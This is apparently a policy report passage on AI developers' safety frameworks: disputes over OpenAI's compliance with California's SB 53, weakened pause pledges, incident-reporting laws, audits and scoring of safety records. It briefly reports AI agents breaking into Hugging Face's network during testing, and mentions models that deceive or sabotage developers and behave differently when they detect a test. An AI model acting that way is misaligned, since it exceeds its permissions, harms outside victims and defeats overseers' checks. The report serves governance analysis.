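### Three disputes over OpenAI's frameworks

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, made the first public allegation that a developer had violated California's SB 53 about a month after the law took effect. The law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. According to its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. It was the first model OpenAI had treated this way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required High models to have safeguards meant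 to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a High model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found no such ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had only substitutes for a definitive test of long-range independence. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

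The second dispute followed the Hugging Face break-in in July. OpenAI's framework says that if a model reaches "Critical" risk, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. Several critics argued that a model able to break into another company by itself had reached Critical (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI did not directly say whether it had, and promised a technical report. Even Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought this was debatable, because the definition mentions security flaws "of all severity levels" and the break-in may not have involved the most severe kind. In September OpenAI rated a new model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical and released it. This did not necessarily breach the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards.

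The third allegation is the easiest to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Under this framework, OpenAI gives every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so the system cards omit that risk even though the July break-in had made it prominent.

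California has to decide whether the missing tiers violate SB 53, but anyone can see from a system card that they are missing. The February dispute was harder to settle because it depended on the meaning of an unclear sentence and on OpenAI's internal tests.

In California's November lawsuit against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta argues more broadly that the company is a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it takes the problem seriously and has strengthened its safeguards since the hack. Until a court rules, a safety record should list all these claims as allegations.

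All three framework disputes concern OpenAI, but that doesn't show that its competitors kept their promises. A watchdog can only accuse a company of breaking a promise if the promise is specific enough to check. Mistral, for example, has never promised to assign tiers, so nobody could bring the complaint about missing tiers against it.

### How the pledges to pause changed

Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

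Anthropic's change to its safety policy is the best documented. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original 2023 policy, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24.

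The table also draws on a comparison by two researchers at GovAI, a research organisation, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic will not train or deploy the model | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| If competitors are less careful | A footnote lets Anthropic lower its safeguards | Anthropic starts from lower safeguards and raises them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead |
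| Security against theft by governments | A requirement for more capable future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards already in place | Required | Still required |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic now promises to delay a very capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second case, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither condition applies if a careless competitor is close to building such a model, even if all the others are careful, so Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a condition applied, because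 Anthropic judges the evidence itself and expects to often have too little.

OpenAI's change is less complete, because its framework still contains the pledge to halt development at the Critical level. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted that the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. The reviewers also judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own pause commitments.

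#### Reasons for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused while its competitors continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive said in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The head of Google DeepMind has expressed a similar concern.

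Anthropic also found that its thresholds did not work as well as it had hoped. Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced the new policy that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low. But passing the tests doesn't prove that the risk is high, and slower laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. A single company also could not provide some of the security that the old policy might have required.

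Williams and Freund also report that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. This incentive matters for any record tied to a reward.

#### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the industry's changes as a "moving goalpost", and one thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined every other company's framework.

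Anthropic let people believe its old pledge was unconditional, though the company's defenders can point out that the footnote made it conditional all along. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that the company was bound to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

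Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a pledge it would not have kept. That is a reasonable view of the new policy, but it also means outsiders could learn little from the old pledge about what Anthropic would do. The argument about competition has a further weakness, because every developer can use it, and if each will pause only when the others do, none has promised to pause first.

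The rewrite may also conflict with the Seoul agreement, in which Anthropic and the other three companies promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't keep below an intolerable level. In Freshfields' summary, that promise has no exception for cases where competitors are careless. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it could avoid a breach by changing them.

Outsiders cannot identify a time when Anthropic should have paused and didn't. The company says the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen. A record that sorted promises only into "kept" and "broken" would therefore miss the most important change of 2026. It needs a third category for promises that a company withdrew before it had to act on them.

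### Seven out of ten or two out of two?

Suppose firm A makes ten safety promises and keeps seven, while firm B makes two and keeps both. Firm A ranks higher if the score counts the promises kept, but firm B ranks higher if it measures the share kept.

If a government scores the share of promises kept, B wins by 100 percent to 70. This rule discourages ambitious promises. Suppose a firm has kept *k* of its *n* promises and is considering another, which it has a probability *p* of keeping. On average its new share will be

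(k + p) ÷ (n + 1)

which is higher than k ÷ n only if *p* is greater than k ÷ n. Firm A should therefore add only promises that it has more than a 70 percent chance of keeping. Firm B can't raise its score at all, and any promise that might fail could lower it.

If the government counts kept promises instead, A wins by 7 to 2. Firms then have a reason to promise as much as possible, because they lose no points for broken promises. They can also split one promise into several. B could divide each of its promises into five small steps and score 10 without doing extra work. Anthropic's rewrite might have raised its score under this rule, since the company dropped one very important pledge and added several smaller ones that are easier to keep and check, such as the regular risk reports.

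A penalty for broken promises would help. If each kept promise earns one point and each broken one costs *c* points, A scores 7 − 3c and B scores 2, so A leads as long as *c* is below about 1.67. A new promise is worth making if

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

or better than a 50 percent chance when *c* is 1, and better than 75 percent when *c* is 3. The government could thus choose how cautious it wants firms to be, but they could still split their promises.

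The government could also ignore who promised what and score every firm on the same list. Suppose the list has 12 items, including six of A's seven kept promises and both of B's. B also does three other things on the list that it never promised. A then scores 6 out of 12 and B scores 5.

| Rule | Firm A | Firm B | What firms gain by doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share kept | 70% | 100% | Making few promises, all of them safe |
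| Number kept | 7 | 2 | Making many small promises |
| Kept minus broken (*c* = 1) | 4 | 2 | Making promises they will probably keep |
| Common list | 50% | 42% | Working on the listed items, promised or not |

The common list is the best basis for a reward, because a firm gains nothing by staying silent or by splitting its promises into smaller ones. It also treats Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek alike, since none of them has a framework. But somebody has to write the list, and firms may neglect whatever it leaves out. The White House study, which used such a list, also shows how an item that doesn't apply to a company can inflate that company's score.

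But a common list does not show that A broke three promises. The record should show the broken promises separately, as evidence of how far to trust A's other statements.

### Freezing promises at the date they were made

A company can hide a broken promise by weakening its policy if raters compare its conduct only with the latest version. Suppose a developer promises in January to give outside testers four weeks with every major model, then shortens this to two weeks in June. If it releases a model in August after giving testers three weeks, it complies with the current policy but breaks the January promise.

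To catch this, whoever keeps the record should save a dated copy of every promise and mark each change as stronger, weaker or withdrawn. Anthropic already makes this fairly easy by publishing old versions of its safety policy with the changes marked. The policy changes often. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0.

Some changes to safety commitments are sensible, so a company shouldn't lose points for every change. In 2024, for example, Anthropic extended the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval led its teams to test often rather than well. Penalizing such corrections would give companies a reason to keep worse policies.

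A notice period would be a better compromise. Anthropic promises to publish changes on or before the day they take effect, so the public may get no warning. If raters kept applying the old policy for six months after a change, the developer in the example would still owe its testers four weeks in August. It could change its policy for later models but could not drop a promise just before a release.

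Companies might respond by writing vaguer promises. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and people scoring safety records could treat ambiguous promises the same way. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to clarify its framework before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, instead of explaining what the framework meant in the system card that came with the model.

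## Which signals would a reliable record need, and how could each be gamed?

Laws now require frontier developers to report some of their safety conduct, so a government keeping a safety record would not have to rely only on press stories and voluntary surveys. But most of these reports are secret, and the laws omit events that any buyer would want to know about. The record would therefore have to combine the legal reports with outside tests, audits and information from staff.

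### What developers must report by law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

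The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a single event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

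The Hugging Face break-in probably met none of these conditions. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that three of the four categories did not apply and that the fourth was doubtful. About 700 agents took part in the attack, yet a state official told a hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

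*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends SB 53 as a first step meant mainly to produce evidence for later laws, but concedes that California will need fuller incident reports. A law meant to produce evidence has a serious gap if it misses the best-known incident of its first year.

New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53, including the four categories. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) shortens the deadline to 72 hours and sends reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same deadline and also requires a yearly independent audit.

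The EU's AI Act reaches further, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk, secure the model, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories send the office their safety framework and a report on each model. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. If the act covers research tests at all, the five-day category fits the Hugging Face break-in far better than anything in SB 53 does.

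| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Four narrow categories, within 15 days | The same four, within 72 hours | The same four, within 72 hours | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Sent to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office |
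| Public | Frameworks, model reports, yearly anonymous totals | The same | The same, plus redacted audit reports | Summaries, where needed to manage risk |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of world sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| So far | No known fine; first totals due from January 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; first totals due from 2028 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits start in 2028, totals in 2029 | Information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic; investigations possible |

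The New York fines come from BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, and the Illinois fines from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

A record keeper could not score a company from California's anonymous totals. But SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports and reports from protected employees to the federal government. New York's office may also share the summaries about internal use with other government bodies. Using these reports to score developers would harm candour less than using the voluntary reports pilots send to NASA, since developers have to file them anyway. But developers would probably write them more defensively.

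The American fines are too small to force disclosure by themselves. In the earlier example, disclosing an incident cost a company $20 million, and a hidden incident had a 10 percent chance of being discovered. A $1 million fine would therefore add only $100,000 to the expected cost of hiding one.

### Seven signals compared

The table shows what each signal could contribute. "Cost of faking" means how hard it would be for a developer to look safer without being safer, assuming nobody applied the safeguard in the last column.

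| Signal | Who observes it | How often it varies | Comparable between developers? | Cost of faking | Likely gaming | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | The developer, sometimes the victim | Irregularly, a few times a year | Poorly, unless all search equally hard | Low | Not looking, or calling an event minor | Fixed list of events; an outsider repeats the search |
| Time to notice and repair | The developer's logs and the victim | With each incident | Well, if every clock starts at the same point | Low | Declaring the "discovery" late | Start the clock at the first alert |
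| Outside tests and access | Evaluators | With each major model | Fairly well, on a standard form | Moderate | Short or shallow access | Guaranteed minimum access |
| Framework audits | Auditors | Yearly | Poorly, because frameworks differ | Moderate | A vague framework or a lenient auditor | Common checklist; assigned auditor |
| Protected staff reports | Employees | Irregularly | Poorly by number, better by how firms handle them | Low | Discouraging reports | Outside channel; anonymous survey |
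| Security of model weights | Security testers | Slowly | Well, if testers use the same methods | High | Preparing for an announced test | Unannounced tests |
| Safety of internal models | Almost only the developer | Every few months | Poorly | Low | Delaying release, or skipping the assessment | Checks triggered by use, not release |

#### Incidents and response times

To estimate what share of a developer's incidents it has found, an auditor can search the same records independently and compare the results. Suppose the developer found 12 incidents and the auditor finds 10, including 8 that the developer had found. The developer's detection rate is then about 80 percent, which suggests about 15 incidents in all (12 ÷ 0.8). Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way.

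With only ten incidents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 44 to 97 percent. The estimate will also be too high if some incidents are hard for anyone to find, because both searches will miss them. Near misses are more common, so an auditor could narrow the interval by counting those too. Even a rough estimate would help correct the bias against developers that look hard for incidents and disclose a lot.

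A developer can also argue that an event doesn't count, so the record should list events that an outsider can recognise from the logs, such as an agent entering a network it had no permission to use, whether or not anyone was hurt. The severity of the harm can go in a separate column. If a model matches the abilities of those above SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but took less computing power, its developer owes California no incident report about it, though the law encourages one. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition that contains this threshold. A record meant for buyers could cover every model they might use and every stronger one the developer runs internally.

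A reliable record would also need response times. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. That delay is better evidence about OpenAI's monitoring than the number of incidents is.

The easiest way for a company to improve its response time is to delay the official discovery. Suppose monitoring software raises an alert on March 1, staff keep it "under review" until March 31, and the company reports the incident on April 10. The response took 10 days counted from the company's discovery date, but 40 counted from the alert. Under SB 53, the reporting deadline runs from discovery. In New York and Illinois, it runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which is harder to postpone but still open to argument.

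A record should time a company's response from the first alert or the first message from a victim, whichever came earlier. It should also show how long the incident went on before anyone noticed, since otherwise a company could improve its times by switching off its alarms. A repair should count only after an outsider has retested it.

#### Outside tests and access

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but sets no minimum. Two companies could both report that outsiders tested their models, even if one gave six people 20 working days (120 person-days) and the other gave two people three days (6 person-days).

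The record should therefore describe evaluators' access in the same terms for every developer. It should list the version tested, the person-days spent testing, whether the developer switched off its safeguards for the test, what internal information the evaluators saw, and who could block publication. Evaluators should send these details straight to the record keeper, though their dependence on developers for access gives them a reason to soften any criticism of it. The terms of access deserve at least as much weight as the results, partly because models may behave differently when they detect a test.

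A developer might also give evaluators an early version and then release a stronger one. The record keeper can catch this by comparing the two versions' identifiers, and can ask for a retest if the model has changed substantially.

#### Did the developer follow its framework?

SB 53 and the Illinois act make a developer's own framework binding, so breaching it can lead to a fine. This gives auditors definite commitments to check, but it favours developers that promise little. In Fortune (2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

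Some frameworks are also too vague to audit. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. An auditor can't check whether the right people approved a release if the framework doesn't identify them. The record should use the same checklist for all developers and count a missing answer as a failure. Companies can also rewrite their promises, but all three state laws require large developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so a record keeper could at least see what changed and when.

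#### Protected staff reports

Employees can see problems that are never logged, such as pressure to approve a release. SB 53 gives some of them strong protection. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with its directors every quarter. A federal contractor who suspects retaliation over a claim has no comparable protection.

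However, the protection covers few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Coverage depends on an employee's responsibilities, so a company could shrink the protected group by having only a small team manage serious risks. Illinois has a version of California's rules, but New York's amending bill has no section on whistleblowers.

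The number of reports is a bad score for the same reason the number of near misses is. Written policies aren't much better. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The record could instead use an anonymous survey that asks the same questions at every developer. The record keeper would draw names from the payroll and contact people directly, so managers couldn't choose who answers. If 200 of a company's 2,000 technical staff replied, the result would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points, assuming those who replied were typical. Managers could still tell everyone what to say, but they would have to trust hundreds of people to keep it secret.

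#### Security of model weights

If a foreign government copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would probably not have to report it to any of the three states until the theft had caused death or injury. The EU's code gives signatories five days to report such a theft.

Developers have good reason to keep their defences secret, but taking a supplier's word for its security has worked badly elsewhere. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) describes how the Defense Department at first let suppliers certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors checked nine contractors and found that they were not meeting many of the requirements, including some of the most basic.

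The department responded with three levels of confidence: low for a supplier's self-assessment, medium if officials had interviewed the supplier and reviewed its security plan, and high if they had inspected the site. A safety record could include a similar level for each developer without revealing how its defences work. To reach the top level, a developer would have to withstand an attack by professional testers at a time it did not choose. The record keeper should also choose the targets, because a developer could otherwise offer its best-defended system.

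#### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and some developers may never release theirs. An unreleased model can still escape or help employees do harm. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on Astra, the model it rated Critical, until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). A record based only on released models would have missed this pause, which was probably to OpenAI's credit.

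The state laws require summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that assesses nothing may have nothing to send. Its framework must describe how it handles this risk, but the description can be vague. In California, a developer can also replace the quarterly schedule with another "reasonable" one by informing the state in writing, while New York and Illinois require the state's agreement.

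Checks should begin when a developer starts using a model widely, whatever its release date. The trigger could be the day the hundredth employee gets access, or the day the model begins working unsupervised on the company's own code. An auditor could compare the developer's list of models with its computing records, because a large training run is hard to hide from someone who can see how the data centres were used. The Future of Life Institute has similarly recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before a model spreads through the company.

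### Who should audit, and how deeply?

Several of these safeguards depend on auditors, and only Illinois requires outside audits of large developers. California's legislators planned to require them from 2030 but removed the rule to satisfy opponents, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature also passed an audit rule, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

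From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the Illinois act, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit can show whether a developer followed its framework, but not whether the framework was good enough.

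The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a broader kind of audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and should also judge its practices against outside standards. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

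Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, which is roughly the best current practice. At higher levels, auditors get more access, examine the whole organisation and rely less on the company's own claims. Level 4 is continuous checking designed to withstand deliberate deception and to be strong enough to support a treaty between rival countries. The proposal treats Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced.

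These levels would suit a safety record because they separate an audit's findings from its thoroughness. A clean Level 3 audit should earn a higher score than a clean Level 1 audit. The levels would also let buyers match scrutiny to risk. An agency that wants a chatbot for its website might accept Level 1, while one that gives AI agents access to classified networks should want a higher level.

#### Cost, secrecy and independence

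Cost was a strong objection to the Defense Department's cybersecurity audits. Schoemaker cites estimates of about $14,300 a year for a supplier's self-assessment and $37,000 for outside certification. After suppliers and agencies complained, the department cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. An audit of a frontier developer would cost far more than $37,000, but only a handful of companies would need one. The Illinois rule applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so even a $5 million audit would cost less than 1 percent of a developer's revenue.

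A shortage of qualified people may be a bigger obstacle than money. The career moves of contributors to *Trust but Verify* suggest how small the field is. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't suggest wrongdoing, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year may hesitate to embarrass it. Requiring auditors to wait before joining a company they had audited would reduce this problem but make the job less attractive.

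An auditor who can inspect a model's defences could leak them, so secrecy is a fair concern. The Illinois act lets developers restrict auditors' copying and note-taking and require them to work on the premises. These limits protect the company but make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work. The developer also redacts the audit report, and the act entitles state officials only to the redacted version. A better arrangement would let officials, or another auditor, visit the premises to read the full report, which the developer already has to keep for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

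The act is weakest on independence. It forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much this can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were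 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from assigning the auditors. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging a safety framework. But the auditors had the same conflict of interest that the Illinois act leaves in place, and the researchers largely removed it without recruiting more honest auditors.

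### Rules for the record keeper

The record keeper should assign auditors and pay them from a fund to which every developer contributes. Otherwise developers can choose lenient auditors, as the factories in Gujarat effectively did. The assignment can't be completely random, because few firms are qualified and any that recently worked for the developer would have to be excluded. A developer should be able to object to an auditor because of a conflict of interest, but not because the auditor was strict last time.

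Definitions of incidents should be final before the year they apply to. Otherwise a company could reclassify its failures afterwards, for example as "feature requests", and an official could change a definition to punish a supplier that has annoyed the government. When new kinds of incident appear during the year, the record keeper should list them without scoring them and add them to the next year's definitions. When a definition changes, scoring one year under both versions would show how much of any change in scores came from the new definition.

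Every score needs detailed published reasons, unlike the thin narratives the inspector general found for most large defence contracts. The reasons should name the evidence, the auditor and the level of access, with dangerous technical details in a sealed annex. Each rater's mark should also be public, but without the rater's name.

Appeals should be short, so that no developer waits until its rating has expired, as the contractor St. Michael's did. A developer could have 14 days to challenge a fact, and someone who neither wrote the score nor buys from the developer could have 30 days to decide. The score should stay visible in the meantime, marked as under appeal.

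A developer that reports its own incident should lose fewer points than one that others expose. Suppose a self-reported incident costs *R* points, an incident that someone else finds costs *H*, and the chance that someone else finds it is *q*. Reporting is the better choice if

R < q × H

Plain incident counts reward silence. A scoring system can correct this by deducting more points for a hidden incident that outsiders discover (H) than for one the developer reports (R). If R is 1 point and H is 5, a developer gains by reporting whenever the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. If outsiders find only one hidden incident in ten, H has to be above 10. R should never fall below zero, because developers could then earn points by staging harmless incidents and reporting them. Credit for searching old records should be a separate item, so that a developer gets it even if it finds nothing.

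Finally, the record keeper should draw its checks at random, as Acea did, and announce them late. Otherwise it would rely on developers' own reports between visits, as OSHA relied on employers' reports. Random checks can also cover a long list with little work. If a developer says that 60 safeguards are in place but 6 are missing, an auditor who picks 15 at random has an 84 percent chance of finding at least one of the missing six. If only one is missing, the chance falls to 25 percent, so the auditor should always check the few safeguards whose failure could be catastrophic.

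## What rewards could such a record support?

A government could reward a developer with a good safety record in six ways. From roughly the smallest to the largest, it could praise the company, inspect it less often, favour it slightly when awarding contracts, help it get cheaper insurance, protect it from some lawsuits, or let it release new models sooner. Giving a careless company one of the larger rewards can do much more harm than praising it, so the larger rewards need a more accurate record.

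### How many rewards would go to the wrong companies?

Suppose a government assesses ten developers, three careful and seven careless, with a test that classifies each kind correctly 80 percent of the time. On average, it rewards 2.4 careful developers (3 × 0.8) and 1.4 careless ones (7 × 0.2). Over many years, about 37 percent of the rewards (1.4 ÷ 3.8) go to careless developers. This share is well above the test's 20 percent error rate because careless developers outnumber careful ones. If seven developers were careful and three careless, only about 10 percent of the rewards would go to careless developers.

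Whether 37 percent is tolerable depends on the reward. Let *b* be the benefit of rewarding a careful developer and *h* the harm of rewarding a careless one. The scheme does more good than harm only if 2.4*b* is greater than 1.4*h*, so *h* must be less than about 1.7 times *b*. A more accurate test can allow rewards that would do more harm if given to a careless developer.

| Accuracy of the test | Careful developers rewarded | Careless developers rewarded | Misplaced rewards | Largest tolerable harm |
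|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 37% | 1.7 × benefit |
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.7 | 21% | 3.9 × benefit |
| 95% | 2.85 | 0.35 | 11% | 8.1 × benefit |
| 99% | 2.97 | 0.07 | 2% | 42 × benefit |

Praising a careless company does little damage, but letting one skip a safety check on a dangerous model might do 100 times as much harm as the same reward does good when a careful company gets it. The test used to decide who gets the reward would then have to be correct about 99.6 percent of the time. Nobody has shown that any measure of AI developers' safety conduct is that accurate.

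A test that is right 80 percent of the time can still give developers a reason to improve. Becoming careful raises a developer's chance of a reward from 20 to 80 percent, so a $10 million reward justifies spending up to $6 million on care. If the test were right only 60 percent of the time, the government would have to offer $30 million for the same incentive. A less accurate test therefore requires a larger reward, even though it also makes large rewards more dangerous.

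Requiring two good results in a row would reduce the share of rewards that go to careless developers. If the errors were independent, 64 percent of careful developers and 4 percent of careless ones would pass both times, and that share would fall to 13 percent. But more than a third of the careful developers would go without a reward. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since an auditor who overlooks a company's internal models one year will probably overlook them the next.

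A large reward can also make the test less accurate. If careless developers study the test until half of them can pass it, the government rewards 3.5 careless developers and 2.4 careful ones, so 59 percent of the rewards are misplaced.

### What a bonus does to unmeasured work

Even a perfectly accurate score can do harm if it covers only part of the job. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task makes time spent on it more valuable to the worker, who then spends less time on the others. If the unmeasured task is essential, and the worker would do a reasonable amount of it without a bonus, the employer may do best to pay no bonus.

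Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff. Some do work that the record measures, such as answering incident alerts, and the rest look for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Assume that *n* people on either task produce √n units of safety. If the developer values both tasks equally, it puts 50 people on each and gets 14.1 units. If a government bonus then doubles the value of measured work to the developer, it shifts to 80 people on measured work and 20 on looking for unlisted dangers. Its measured result rises by 26 percent, but its total safety falls by 5 percent, to 13.4 units.

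The outcome is better if the bonus also leads the company to hire more safety staff. With 150 staff split in the same proportion, it would have 120 people on measured work and 30 on unmeasured work, and total safety would rise to 16.4 units. A government should check whether a developer's safety staff is growing or only being moved to measured work. The reward should be small where the record misses a lot of important work.

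### Recognition and fewer inspections

The main current proposal for recognition comes from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI. Under Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a government sets safety goals and authorises private groups of experts to check whether companies meet them. A company that passes may display a "gold standard" seal. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026 (Fathom, 2026), and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in May.

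California went further in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for designating verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards are still developing and California's might conflict with them.

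A seal is easy to grant and withdraw, which suits an imperfect measure. But it doesn't reward a company for improving after it passes, and customers may assume the verifier checked more than it did.

Fewer inspections are a worse reward. American regulators have offered them to firms with good workplace safety and environmental records, and ended up with less evidence about those firms. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal AI law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government keep examining developers even if private verifiers later took over much of the work.

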